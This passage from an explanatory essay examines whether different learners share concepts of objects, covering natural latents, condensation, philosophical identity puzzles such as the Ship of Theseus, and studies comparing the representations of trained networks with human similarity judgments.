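The losses add up to about 0.168 bits in the first run and 0.246 in the second. Even with all four features, 0.099 bits of uncertainty remained about each run's labels. Wentworth and Lorell bound the uncertainty about a run's label, given the other run's label, by adding the run's total loss to the 0.099 bits from each run. This gives a bound of 0.168 + 0.099 + 0.099 = 0.366 bits for the first run's label and 0.444 for the second's.

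The measured uncertainty was 0.222 bits in both directions, about the same as in a choice between two options when one has a 96% chance of being right. Each label had an entropy of about 1.57 bits, so the runs shared about 86% of the information in their labels.

If Alice and Bob are people, they can now learn a name for each cluster from about one flower. Someone shows them the flower and says the cluster's name, which is Byrnes's second stage.

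The test is very weak evidence, though, that different learners share concepts. Both runs used the same program, flowers and four features, so they differed only in where they started. The two models also made slightly different predictions about new flowers, a difference the bounds don't account for. The test is more useful for showing that researchers can calculate the errors for real data, and that the bounds were not absurdly loose in this case.

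### The teacup

The iris features came from people who had already picked out flowers and petals. Wentworth and Lorell's other example starts at a lower level, with a simulation of the particles in a moving teacup.

Suppose the simulation tracks 1,000 particles at 100 moments, using three numbers for each particle's position and three for its orientation, for a total of 600,000 numbers. Because a teacup is rigid, its particles keep the same arrangement. A learner can therefore describe the whole motion with the trajectory of one reference particle (600 numbers) and the arrangement of the others relative to it (5,994 numbers). Wentworth and Lorell call this arrangement the cup's geometry and argue that the geometry and the trajectory are both natural latents, but over different parts of the data.

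For the cup's geometry, the parts are the cup's states at widely separated times. The geometry doesn't change, so a learner can work it out from any one of these states. If the cup moves around randomly for long enough, its earlier position no longer helps predict its later one, and the geometry is the only information the two states share.

For the trajectory, the parts are the paths of individual particles. Anyone who knows the geometry can work out the cup's path from the path of any one particle. Once they know the cup's path, they can also work out every particle's path, so one particle's path gives no further information about another's.

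Wentworth and Lorell therefore treat a particular teacup as something that stays the same across time, much as in Wentworth's earlier definition of an object. They use clustering to find kinds. A learner with models of many objects may find that some geometries form a cluster, and "teacup" would name that cluster. Verbs would name clusters of trajectories, such as "free fall". Their account thus combines both sides of the original dispute.

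They present this as a sketch with large gaps. The most serious is that they don't specify which features a learner should use to cluster geometries. The approach can find one cup without humans choosing the features, but the problem returns when it has to find cups in general.

Another problem is that the definition lumps objects together. If a saucer is on the same table as the cup, the arrangements of both last through time, so the natural latent is one variable describing both. The sketch also depends on objects being rigid, but flowers bend and grow. If a flower's inner structure changes almost completely in ten days, as in our earlier example, that structure is redundant over a few hours but not over a few weeks, so it couldn't be a single latent variable for the flower's whole life.

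### What the theorems assume

A more basic difficulty is that Alice and Bob must make exactly the same predictions. The theorems allow small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not small differences between the two sets of predictions. Wentworth and Lorell wrote in their earlier post that they did not know how to handle approximate agreement, and that their first attempt had failed. A botanist and a child don't make the same predictions about a flower, and neither would a person and a machine that was much better at predicting. In these cases, the theorems apply only to what the two predict equally well.

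A commenter argued that a learner designed only to predict its own sensory input might model everything from its own point of view, and that humans may think in terms of a shared, objective world largely because they need to talk to one another. If so, the theorems start from a way of thinking that communication helped to create. Wentworth called this an interesting point that he had not considered. He tentatively replied that we should understand the concepts minds can share before the ones they can't, and that learners in realistic surroundings may not use the unshareable ones much.

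The learners also have to divide the data into the same parts. In *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed critique of Wentworth's program, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023) showed why with an example of two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. Each particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But physicists also describe pairs of particles by their center of mass and the distance between them. In that description, only the center of mass reveals the side, so the side is no longer redundant.

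The 2025 theorems do not resolve this objection, because they assume that Alice and Bob agree on the parts. Wentworth defends this assumption by arguing that different learners will probably agree about which things are near each other in space and time, so each part can be the state of the world at one place and time. A center of mass would not qualify, because it mixes information from two places. This is a reasonable starting point, but a learner would need some reason to keep using such parts when other descriptions make its predictions simpler, as the center of mass often does.

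The 2025 paper does better on two of the critique's other points. Jenner and colleagues objected that Wentworth's results described what happens at infinite distance, while most useful concepts matter only nearby. The speed of a rotating gear, for example, doesn't matter to anyone in another galaxy. The new theorems apply to two ordinary parts of the world and give explicit bounds on the errors. Jenner and colleagues also found only informal arguments for some central claims, including those about the smallest latent variable that makes the parts independent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a natural latent is the smallest such variable, using a simpler definition of redundancy than the one Jenner and colleagues criticized.

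The first of two remaining objections is that information can be present but impossible to use. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a message scrambled by a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled version contains all the information in the original, but nobody can read it. Similarly, Bob's latent variable could determine Alice's even though no one could ever compute Alice's from it. This is probably the most important limitation for anyone who wants to find human concepts inside a machine.

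The other objection is that the theory doesn't determine where one concept ends and another begins. Any patch of a gear reveals the gear's temperature and rotation speed, so a natural latent for the patches contains both. People treat these as two concepts, but the theorems would apply equally well to a learner that tracked two different mixtures of them.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) describes how a model can divide its information among many latent variables. *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) summarizes the theory's main claim: there is a right answer to what the concepts in some data are, and any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on it.

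The theory sorts latent variables by which observations they contribute to. For any group of observations, we add up the bits in every variable that contributes to at least one of them and compare the total with the group's entropy. The total can't be lower than the entropy, and in a good condensation it is only slightly higher for every group.

The two hidden coins illustrate this too. Suppose someone picks one of them and tosses it ten times, then ten times more. Alice's model has one variable for the coin (1 bit), which contributes to both runs, and a private variable for the remaining details of each run (about 4.69 bits each). She can describe either run alone in 5.69 bits, almost exactly its entropy. Bob's model puts the entire first run into a variable that contributes to both runs, and has a private variable for what is still uncertain about the second. Both models take about 10.38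 bits to describe the two runs together. But Bob also needs 10.38 bits to describe the second run alone, because his description has to include the first run.

So the two models compress the data equally well, but only Alice's separates what the runs share from what they don't. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) compares ordinary compression to mashing all the information together, and condensation to sorting it into droplets, only a few of which are needed to answer a typical question.

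*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) applies the theory to 36 points that form four clusters in two groups. A good condensation has a variable for the center of each cluster, another for the center of each group, and one for the shape all the clusters share. Nobody has to specify this hierarchy in advance, because models that arrange the information differently score worse.

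If two models have perfect scores for every group of observations, then each latent variable in one, together with the broader variables above it, determines its counterpart in the other. A perfect score requires that any single observation reveal every variable that contributes to it, except for details specific to that observation. This redundancy would also explain how a child could learn a word from one example.

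Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case, in which one variable contributes to all the observations and every other variable contributes to only one. Condensation can also describe partial sharing, with one variable for what all flowers share and another for what only roses share. But it merges two variables if they contribute to exactly the same observations, so it would still combine the gear's temperature and speed. It also starts from a given list of observations, so the problem of choosing the parts remains.

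Variety in the data might help separate such mixtures. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* that a learner can identify hidden concepts if the classes of data it sees are diverse enough, without assuming what type the concepts are or how they produce the data. When the conditions hold for only some concepts, the researchers can still give guarantees for those.

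Eisenstat also has a theorem for imperfect scores, but its conclusions are harder to interpret. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), he describes stricter conditions that give neater results. He says he would like examples that meet them and are less artificial than his own, in which each observation is the sum of a few hidden dice rolls.

Ordinary scenes are harder. A model of a tree might have one latent variable for its overall shape and others for the details of each branch. If the branches are small compared with the tree, a learner can infer the overall shape without seeing any particular branch, and the variables stay separate. If a branch makes up much of the tree, information about the branch and the overall shape gets mixed, and the neat results no longer apply.

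Two learners may have concepts that correspond only loosely. Eisenstat considers a point that wanders randomly along a line. A learner can summarize the point's path by recording its position at certain moments. If two learners choose different moments, none of their records will match exactly, but each learner can estimate any one of the other's records from a few of their own. Their concepts would be related like words in two languages, where translating a single word often takes a short phrase.

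## Where the two definitions agree and where they diverge

Wentworth expects clustering and his boundary criterion to find mostly the same objects, because a learner that infers hidden causes should infer persistent structure.

Suppose someone notes which way a leaf's veins fork at ten places. The next day she looks at the leaf in the same spot, and nine of the ten forks match. If the leaf has a lasting vein pattern and she misreads each fork 10% of the time, the probability of this particular result is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. If nothing lasts overnight and each fork is equally likely to go left or right, the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The match therefore favors a lasting pattern by about 40 to 1. She can reasonably expect that the forks too small to see have lasted too.

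Wentworth describes his criterion as a way to look for structures that roughly Bayesian clustering could identify in principle. If he is right, clustering could find any persistent structure that affects what the learner observes, but it might also find things that aren't persistent structures. Byrnes asked whether recurring patterns and low-level structure always go together, so we need to look for recurring patterns without low-level structure as well as low-level structure without recurring patterns.

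### Running, cold, emotion and grammar

Byrnes listed "grammar", "running", "emotion" and "cold" as patterns without low-level structure, and Wentworth accepted all four. The criterion can track a runner by her boundary, but it still tracks her in the same way after she sits down. By then the running has stopped, but almost all her inner structure remains.

People use these four words every day, so nobody has to point the patterns out to them. The examples refute the broad claim that every recurring pattern comes from a persistent object. They weaken the claim about physical objects much less, because a definition of an object doesn't have to cover running.

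Wentworth's later work on natural latents addresses some of these cases. Running, like free fall, could be a cluster of trajectories. Temperature is a natural latent, but how cold something feels also depends on how fast it draws heat from the hand, so a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature. Someone's anger explains both her facial expression and her voice, and an observer can often infer it from either. One can infer the same grammar from either of two long English books, but the books also share words and subjects that the grammar doesn't explain.

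Mathematical concepts are harder for Wentworth to account for. In episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022), he said that a group (a set with an operation that obeys certain rules) is clearly a natural abstraction, but that his framework doesn't handle it at all.

### Cells before microscopes

Byrnes couldn't think of a persistent structure that lacked a recurring pattern. He guessed that people would immediately recognize any such structure as a pattern if someone highlighted it in a picture. Wentworth suggested cells as an example, since they were objects by his criterion long before anyone had a concept of them. He also accepted another commenter's example, a flower with one particular cell left out. He argued that people may find such things weird, but can see that each one is well defined and can keep track of it once someone points it out.

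This defense works well for cells. Microscopes gave people new data in which cells appear again and again, and a program that clustered the same images could find them too. The two definitions disagreed only while the data lacked detail. So a machine with better sensors could have many valid categories that people would find unfamiliar, as Byrnes predicted, but could learn.

People's acceptance of the flower without its cell means much less. They can follow the flower and the cell and subtract the cell from the flower, but they could do the same with any other cell, so their acceptance shows only that they can combine concepts they already have.

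Wentworth may also have conceded too much here, because his criterion penalizes complicated boundaries. The commenter's example excludes cell number 13,749,788,206 from the flower. Picking out one cell from that many takes about 34 bits, and excluding it saves no bits elsewhere. Putting the cell back would therefore improve the score, and code that refined the outline would return the whole flower. That is helpful if the user drew the outline carelessly, but wrong if she meant to exclude the cell. Clustering wouldn't find the flower without that cell either, so the two definitions agree.

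### One cloud or a million

The philosopher Peter Unger turned this kind of case into a general puzzle in 1980. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* explains, a cloud has outlying droplets that are neither clearly part of it nor clearly separate. Each way of including some and excluding others gives an equally good candidate for being the cloud. Twenty doubtful droplets give more than a million candidates, yet people see one cloud. A flower also has doubtful parts, such as a pollen grain that is coming loose.

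The philosopher David Lewis suggested that we normally count things as one if they are almost identical. This fits both definitions, because a clustering method would get nearly the same measurements from every candidate, and someone who wanted to follow the flower could use any of them.

Lewis's suggestion doesn't work for a mountain with two peaks, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Quine. Someone might reasonably count one mountain or two, but not three (each peak and the whole). Both definitions could return all three as candidates. So when Wentworth's code lists several candidates, it also needs a rule for which ones to count together. One proposal is to count only things that don't overlap, which would never give three mountains.

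### Halves, seats and mainlands

People can talk about "this cubic meter of air", but Wentworth says there is no useful sense in which it lasts over time. Someone can track the same region of a room, but not the same air. Rips and Hespos (2015), in *Divisions of the Physical World*, point out that part of a quantity of wood is still wood, while part of a chair is not a chair. Air is like wood in this respect. A learner could find "air" by clustering samples, since they are much alike, but neither clustering nor the criterion would give it a reason to treat one particular cubic meter as an object.

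Wentworth groups the cubic meter of air with the north half of a flower, but the two differ. The half keeps its arrangement of cells, so a boundary can follow it. What it lacks is an edge of its own. Moving the cut over by one cell makes almost no difference to the score, so the criterion gives no reason to cut there. (The phrase is also ambiguous. If someone turns the pot around, the half that faced north now faces south.)

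Wentworth can imagine a culture with a word for the north half, perhaps because that half gets a different amount of sun and its condition therefore reveals something about its surroundings. A clustering method could also separate north halves from south halves if they differed in this way. Under both definitions, whether the north half gets its own concept depends on what the learner wants to know about.

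The seat of a one-piece plastic chair is a harder case because it also has no edge of its own, yet everyone has a word for it. Wentworth suggested, though he said he hadn't fully thought it through, that the chair is the natural object and people locate the seat relative to it. If the chair changed shape dramatically, there might be no good way to say which part was the seat. A detachable seat would itself be a natural object.

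That explains how people keep track of the seat, but not why they single it out. To explain why, Tversky and Hemenway argue that most of our behavior is directed at parts of objects, and that the names of parts seem to follow natural breaks in perception and behavior. For example, people sit on the seat and lean against the back. Clustering can use this link between parts and behavior, because chairs of many designs have a level surface at about knee height where people sit. The definitions diverge here, and clustering comes closer to the human concept.

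Wentworth could reply that the person sitting is one of the "far-away" things that matter. His approach allows the answer to vary with where the information goes. In the AXRP interview, he discussed a house that beams a television show in one direction and the residents' heart rates in another, and agreed that different directions may give different abstractions. But if someone has to specify that sitting matters, the definition is no longer independent of people.

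The commenter who gave the example of the seat also suggested "the mainland" as a concept that makes sense only from a human point of view. Wentworth was fairly sure that his approach would count it as an object. He seems right about the land, which has a coast and keeps its shape. But for someone on the Isle of Wight, the mainland is Great Britain, which is an island to someone in France. His criterion could identify Great Britain as an object, but calling it the mainland also requires a point of view.

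### Rabbits and their parts

Even a natural object has natural parts, so pointing can be ambiguous. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and pointing won't settle which, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one.

Both definitions narrow down what a word is likely to mean, but they leave more than one possibility. Ears recur from rabbit to rabbit and are mostly surrounded by air, so an ear is a good candidate, while an arbitrary slice through the rabbit's middle is not. Wentworth's code resolves the remaining ambiguity using an outline supplied by the user, which a child learning a word usually doesn't have.

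### Dogs and tree trunks

Philosophers have also invented objects that almost nobody believes in. Korman, in *Objects*, defends the ordinary view that there are dogs and tree trunks but no "trogs", objects made up of a dog and a tree trunk. He also rejects "incars", which would look just like cars in a garage but cease to exist if their matter left the garage.

The criterion gives a good reason to reject incars, because a boundary that stops at the garage door leaves the car's inner structure outside once the car drives away. For the earlier object with 100 unchanging bits, such a boundary would raise the score from 5 bits to 100. A learner that linked successive glimpses would also follow the car out of the garage.

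A trog, the combination of a dog and a tree trunk, is a harder case. If the dog and the trunk each score 5 bits, a boundary around both scores about 10. Any small change that left out part of either would make the score worse, so the trog is a local minimum too. This is harmless if the user outlines only the dog, but it matters if the criterion is supposed to define which objects there are. Requiring objects to be connected, as Doubrovinski does, would exclude the trog. A learner that grouped things by movement would also keep the dog and the trunk apart.

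Lewis's trout-turkey, made of the front half of a trout and the back half of a turkey, has a further problem because its boundary cuts through both animals. Sider (2007) argues in *Parthood* that whether an object has arbitrary smaller parts and whether it belongs to larger combinations are separate questions, though they seem symmetrical. They also have different answers under Wentworth's criterion, which excludes arbitrary halves but allows combinations of whole objects.

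### Two boats called Drifter

In Thomas Hobbes's version of the Ship of Theseus, someone keeps the planks removed during repairs and builds a second ship from them. Rose, Machery and colleagues (2020), in *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, told a similar story about a rowboat called Drifter to 2,722 people in 22 countries, then asked which of the two boats was Drifter. Among the 2,426 who passed a comprehension check, 64% chose the repaired boat. The share was 82% in Italy and 50% in Mongolia. Among the Nasa, an indigenous people in Colombia, 71% chose the boat built from the old planks. People on both sides were confident, rating their certainty at about 79% on average.

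That survey made people choose one boat. Five later studies of British and American participants also let them accept both, for example by saying that there is a sense in which each boat is Drifter. Between 44% and 71% of participants did so, making it the most common response in every study. When participants then had to pick one boat, 66% picked the repaired one if John's friends wanted Drifter for an outing, but only 50% did if they wanted it for a museum exhibition. These two results come from separate studies with different participants, but they fit the view that the answer depends on why someone is tracking the boat.

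Wentworth says his method would also return both boats. The old planks carry the structure of the wood into the rebuilt boat, while the nails and the order of the boards may change. Which boundary is better depends on whether those connections affect anything "far away". So far, returning both boats matches people's hesitation and is better than returning only one.

However, the criterion may give the old planks too much weight. Suppose the boat has 50 planks, and the grain of each contains 20 bits of lasting detail. If the boundary stays with the repaired boat, it excludes the 50 old planks after John removes them and includes 50 new ones that used to be outside. By our calculation, this adds 2,000 bits to the score. A boundary that follows the old planks avoids this increase, but requires a description of their routes to the shed and back. If that description takes fewer than 2,000 bits,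 or 40 per plank, the criterion favors the old planks.

Real grain contains far more than 20 bits, so the criterion could easily favor the old planks when most people don't. The calculation also barely depends on whether John rebuilds the boat. If he had left the planks in a heap, following them would still save those bits, though hardly anyone would call the heap Drifter. Wentworth could count the shed as nearby, but then a person would have made the decision. Flowers mostly avoid this problem because a discarded water molecule carries no record of the flower it came from.

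Clustering also gives two answers, because a learner that links successive views will follow the repaired boat, while one that compares wood grain will follow the old planks.

### Division and teleportation

When a bacterium divides, each half gets a copy of its DNA. A boundary that follows only one half leaves a copy outside, so the criterion gives some reason to follow both halves, and eventually the whole colony. Clustering by appearance doesn't provide a way to choose between the halves either. Wentworth accepts that there are several reasonable boundaries. But a commenter wanted the algorithm to be able to conclude that one flower had become two, which a list of boundaries doesn't show.

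People's answers are also unsettled. In experiments with a story about an iceberg that breaks in two, between 32% and 54% of participants said that both pieces were the original iceberg. Taken literally, this would mean that the two pieces are the same iceberg, even though one is to the east and the other to the west.

*Is personal identity intransitive?* reports less of this confusion in judgments about people. Most participants chose one candidate if there was any reason to favor it. Even when the two candidates were identical, participants answered more consistently once they understood what their answers committed them to in practice. If the same is true of objects, an algorithm that reports several answers may match people's first reactions better than their considered judgments.

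Another commenter asked about a flower that a *Star Trek* teleporter takes apart and rebuilds somewhere else. Wentworth did not answer this directly, but he said that a ship rebuilt exactly, down to its molecules, would unambiguously be the same ship. Under his criterion, the teleported flower should therefore count as the original, because a boundary that stopped at the teleporter would leave all the flower's inner structure outside. A learner that relied on appearance would also classify it as the original, but one that required an unbroken path would classify it as a new flower.

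If the teleporter failed to destroy the original, there would be two flowers with the same structure, as with the bacterium. So whether the rebuilt flower is the original depends partly on what happened to the other flower. *Is personal identity intransitive?* found a similar pattern in people's judgments, where the individual they chose depended on how strong a claim the other candidate had.

### Words that depend on the listener

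Byrnes later gave Wentworth a longer list of words, this time to show that some concepts can't be described without describing the human learner. "Behind" implies someone looking at a scene from a particular place, "contaminate" implies someone with preferences, and "salient" implies someone whose attention can be drawn. He argued that visual words such as "edge" and "dappled" depend on how the human visual system is built. "Butterfingers" and "I'm feeling down" require a listener who understands analogies. "Much", as in "too much", often implies a norm, and "and" and "but" reflect how a listener processes a sentence as it arrives.

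Wentworth called this some of the most useful criticism he had received in four years of work on the subject. He conceded most of the argument about "feeling down", "much" and the connotations of "contaminate". Those connotations depend on what people want, which is why salt contaminates drinking water but seasons soup. An alien might learn such concepts to understand humans, but Wentworth agreed that it would probably have to model much of the human learning algorithm to do so. He also accepted that "and" and "but" are quite specific to human language, and that "butterfingers" is hard to explain without a general account of analogy.

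He disagreed about "edge" and "dappled", because he recalled that researchers had found similar features in artificial neural networks for vision. He argued that such words may require vision without requiring a human brain, and thought "behind" was probably similar. He accepted that "salient" implies a focus of attention, but guessed that one could describe this without describing most of the human learning algorithm.

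The networks are good evidence that detecting edges doesn't require a human brain, but they don't fully answer Byrnes. He claimed that, because of how the visual cortex is built, people separate edges from textures in a way that networks trained on a standard set of photographs do not. People and networks could both detect edges and still use them differently.

The word "salient" also led to a disagreement about whether salience depends on the observer's interests. One commenter suggested that things are salient when some property, such as size, is unusually large. The reply was that someone who once suffered a traumatic squirrel attack may find squirrels salient when nobody else does. The first commenter answered that squirrel attacks have a correct rate, and a superintelligence would simply estimate it better, but admitted that people also care about being attacked. Better estimates would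 not make a machine care about that too.

In the AXRP interview, Wentworth suggested that if a word has no natural abstraction behind it, people who use it will keep confusing one another. Most of Byrnes's words easily pass this test, but similar brains would be enough to explain that, as with fast word learning.

Few of these words name physical objects, so they are mainly evidence against extending Wentworth's approach to all of language. Of the objects in this section, the seat is closest to Byrnes's examples, because finding it depends so much on what people do.

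In this table, "clustering" means a learner that can use movement and position as well as appearance.

| Case | Clustering | Wentworth's criterion | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, cold, emotion, grammar | Finds patterns | No object | Everyday concepts |
| Cells | Finds them in microscope images | Objects | Accepted after microscopes |
| Flower minus one cell | No separate object | Returns the whole flower | Can follow it if asked |
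| North half of a flower | Only if the halves differ | Lasts, but has no edge | Understand it, but rarely need it |
| Cubic meter of air | Finds air, not this portion | No lasting object | Can follow the region, not the air |
| Seat of a one-piece chair | Finds it across many chairs | Only relative to the chair | Everyday concept |
| The mainland | Finds land; the name needs a viewpoint | Finds land; the name needs a viewpoint | Everyday concept |
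| Dog plus tree trunk | Two objects | Allows the pair unless objects must be connected | Two objects |
| Ship of Theseus | Either ship, depending on features | Both candidates, perhaps favoring the old planks | Divided; many accept both |
| Dividing bacterium | Cannot choose a half | Several candidates, perhaps favoring the pair | Unsettled in similar cases |
| Teleported flower | Depends on whether the path matters | Same flower if the original is gone | May depend on whether the original survives |

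## What trained networks learn about objects

Researchers can look inside a trained neural network much more easily than inside a brain. When a network processes a picture of a rose, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a representation. Pictures with similar representations are close together, like robins in Yudkowsky's thingspace. If a network trained without human categories still arranged objects the way people do, that would be some evidence that the categories come from the world and not only from us.

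### Comparing similarities

To study how people judge similarity, researchers often show them three pictures, such as a rose, a tulip and a truck, and ask which is the odd one out. Someone who picks the truck has judged the rose and the tulip to be the most alike. With enough of these choices, researchers can estimate how similar any two objects seem to people in general.

The usual next step is to correlate people's distances with the network's, but the correlation can be high even when the network misses distinctions that people make. Suppose that for people the distance is 2 between a cat and a dog, 1 between a car and a truck, and 8, 9, 9 and 10 between the animals and the vehicles. If a network only distinguishes animals from vehicles, with distances of 0 within each group and 1 between them, the correlation is 0.98, even though the network can't tell a cat from a dog.

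In a harder test, the names are removed and a program has to work out which object is which from the distances alone. Suppose people's distances are 1 between a rose and a tulip, 5 between the rose and a truck, and 6 between the tulip and the truck. The network has three unlabeled items, with distances of 5 between P and Q, 6 between P and R, and 1 between Q and R. These match exactly if P is the truck, Q the rose and R the tulip. Swapping the two flowers gives a total squared error of 2, while swapping the rose and the truck gives 50. Because confusing similar objects adds little error, the network has to match people's finer distinctions quite closely for the program to tell a rose from a tulip.

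Researchers can also test whether categories are separable, meaning that a simple boundary divides a network's representations of, say, roses from those of tulips. If the categories are separable, the network has the information it needs to distinguish them, but it may still not treat them as two kinds, since the researchers drew the boundary.

### Matching objects without their names

In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of similarity test on 1,854 objects. The human distances came from 4.7 million odd-one-out choices. Of the 24 trained networks, some had learned from category labels, some from captions (a method called CLIP), some from pictures alone (self-supervised learning), and the rest from pictures alone before further training with labels.

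The ordinary correlations differed little between these groups. They were about 0.4 for the networks trained with labels and most of the self-supervised ones, and about 0.5 for CLIP. The differences were much larger when the program had to match objects without names. With three CLIP networks, it matched about 20% of the objects correctly, compared with about 0.05% by chance. With some networks trained with labels, it matched about 10%, and with no self-supervised network did it do better than chance.

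A failed match is hard to interpret, because the program can get stuck on a poor solution. It scored near chance for many of the CLIP and label-trained networks too. Takahashi and colleagues therefore also reported the most accurate of 500 attempts for each network. Most networks trained with labels or captions now reached about 10%, while the best self-supervised network reached only 1.46%. (Picking out the most accurate attempt requires the right answers, so this is no longer a match without labels.)

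Self-supervised networks did better on broad categories such as animals, tools and vehicles. When the researchers clustered the representations, the clusters from most of these networks matched the human categories about as well as the clusters from label-trained networks.

Many of the CLIP networks had trained on far more pictures than the self-supervised networks, so comparing the two groups is not entirely fair. A better comparison is between the same networks before and after training with labels. Two self-supervised networks that had matched human judgments only at chance reached about 10% after this training, so the labels probably helped to produce human-like fine distinctions. This supports Byrnes's suspicion that human categories have to enter the process somewhere. But the people in the study were adults who knew the objects' names, and their judgments may have depended on language.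 Young infants might be more like the self-supervised networks.

### Categories the network had not encountered

In *Exploring Internal Representation of Self-Supervised Networks*, Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025) trained a network without labels on small pictures from 50 categories, then tested whether its representations could separate 50 new ones. For each new category, they averaged the representations of ten pictures. They then compared two categories at a time, assigning each further picture to the category with the nearer average. This classified about 89% of pictures correctly using an early layer and 86% using a later one, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar network trained with labels reached about 90% at the later layer.

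The researchers then clustered the categories, treating two as close together if the network often confused them. The clusters largely matched broad human categories. On another set of ten categories, the network's pattern of mistakes had a rank correlation of 0.8 to 0.9 with that of 2,750 people.

These results look much more favorable to self-supervised learning than those of Takahashi and colleagues, but the tests were easier. Telling two categories apart is usually easier than finding one object among 1,854. In the comparison with people, six of the ten categories were animals and four were vehicles, so a learner could do well by mostly confusing animals with animals and vehicles with vehicles. Both studies provide evidence that a network can learn broad categories from pictures alone, but much less evidence that it can learn people's finer ones.

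People also influenced the network without labeling anything. During training, it received two versions of each picture, altered by changes such as cropping, flipping and recoloring, and learned to give them similar representations. Whoever chose these changes had already assumed, sensibly, that a flower is the same thing when it is off-center or a different color, so the network did not discover this itself.

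### Concepts from text

A language model has the opposite problem, since its training text is full of human categories but gives it no sensory contact with objects such as flowers. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models trained only to predict the next word in a text. They gave a model a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. After 24 examples of the task, the language model LLaMA3-70B gave exactly the right word 89% of the time. The researchers used the model's representation of each description as its concept of the object.

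These concepts predicted which of three pictures people would choose as the odd one out 52.4% of the time. Guessing would get 33.3%, and disagreement among people limits even a perfect model to about 67.7%, so the language model got a little over halfway from chance to that limit. Its representations also put objects in the right broad category 90.6% of the time. For 48 of 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as the speed of animals, its ratings correlated with people's at above 0.5.

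The model did worst when people chose by color or texture. Xu and colleagues compare this with earlier research on people blind from birth, who know about colors mainly by inference and differ from sighted people in what they know. This fits Wentworth and Lorell's expectation that different minds will agree less about words like "red".

The study's data were sentences written by people who already had the concepts. It therefore shows that a learner can recover a surprising amount of a concept from language, but not whether a learner so different from us would have formed the concept without learning from human language.

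### Learning new tasks quickly

Davis argued that a learner's interests determine which features it should compare. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) tested the related idea that human representations are organized as they are because people constantly have to learn new tasks from a few examples.

The researchers started with four networks already trained on pictures, with or without text, and left them unchanged. Another network received their representations one picture at a time and had to use feedback to work out a hidden rule, such as whether a picture contained a small animal. Each sequence of 120 pictures had one rule, and training used 7,251 rules. The network learned to reweight and combine the original features. The researchers then checked whether the reweighted features were more like people's than the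 original features were.

The new features predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than the old ones for all four starting networks. They also predicted more accurately how 91 people learned hidden categories. When 82 people learned which pictures earned rewards, the new features improved predictions for two of the networks but made no clear difference for the other two. They also better predicted activity in higher visual areas of the brain, though the brain data came from only three people.

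Another network trained on the same rules but had a separate output for each, so it never had to infer which one applied. It usually matched people less well, so the need to learn quickly seems to matter, not just practice with the rules. This fits Davis's view, but it also suggests that a learner with many changing interests may need different features from one with a fixed set of interests.

The rules came from CLIP, which had learned from human captions. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks therefore depend on the kinds of concept CLIP can represent. They also found that rules about textures and parts of objects worked less well than rules about whole categories, but there were only 499 texture and part rules, and this small number may explain some of the difference.

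Matches between networks and brains can also be weaker than they sound. CATS Net, a system described in March 2026, compresses each category into 20 numbers and uses them to decide whether a picture belongs to that category. After the researchers controlled for the visual features the system started with, the similarities between its concepts correlated at about 0.04 with activity in the part of visual cortex that recognizes objects. Noise in the brain data limits the highest possible correlation to about 0.25, and even similarities derived from human judgments reached about 0.06.

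The correlation of 0.04 was similar across 30 separately trained copies of CATS Net. But the researchers averaged over the same 26 people for every copy, so this consistency doesn't show how much the result would vary with different people. Even if it is real, a correlation this small can leave most of the brain's organization unexplained.

### One object per picture

These comparisons concern kinds of objects rather than individual ones. In the odd-one-out tests, each picture shows a single named object, usually near the middle, so the photographer has already picked it out from its surroundings. A network could match people's judgments perfectly and still be unable to separate or follow individual objects, such as flowers.

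Researchers could instead test whether a network distinguishes individual objects by asking it which parts of a scene would move together. Pulling a flower's stem moves the petals but not the wall behind them, while pushing the pot moves both the pot and the flower. The right answer doesn't depend on what anyone calls these things, and the test is similar to Kellman and Spelke's with the moving rod. To find out whether a network follows individuals, researchers could show it a video in which two identical flowers pass behind a screen, then ask which is which. The flowers' paths would determine the answer only if enough of each path were visible.

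### Do different networks converge?

If the world determines which concepts are useful, networks that learn from different data should come to resemble one another. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that this is already happening. In their view, pictures and text are projections of the same reality, and networks will converge on a shared statistical model of it as they get larger and learn from more varied data and tasks.

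One test of the claim uses captioned pictures. For each picture, we find the ten pictures closest to it according to a vision network and the ten captions closest to its caption according to a language model. The score is the fraction of those ten pictures whose captions are also among the ten captions, so three matches give a score of 0.3. With 1,024 pictures, chance would give about 0.01.

Networks have many layers, and researchers usually report the pair of layers that agrees best. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 possible pairs, so the best pair may score well partly by luck. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) corrects for this by shuffling the captions 500 times and checking how well the best pair scores when the captions belong to the wrong pictures.

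Corrections like this have narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that measures of how networks arrange items overall no longer show convergence as the networks grow, but that networks still become more alike in which items are neighbors. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, which compares 12 language models with 17 vision networks, finds some convergence in the overall arrangement too, but less when the test requires distances to match more closely.

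*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) addresses doubts about whether the trend continues in newer language models, and finds that it does if the captions are clean and informative. But a vision network and a language model still agree much less than two vision networks or two language models do.

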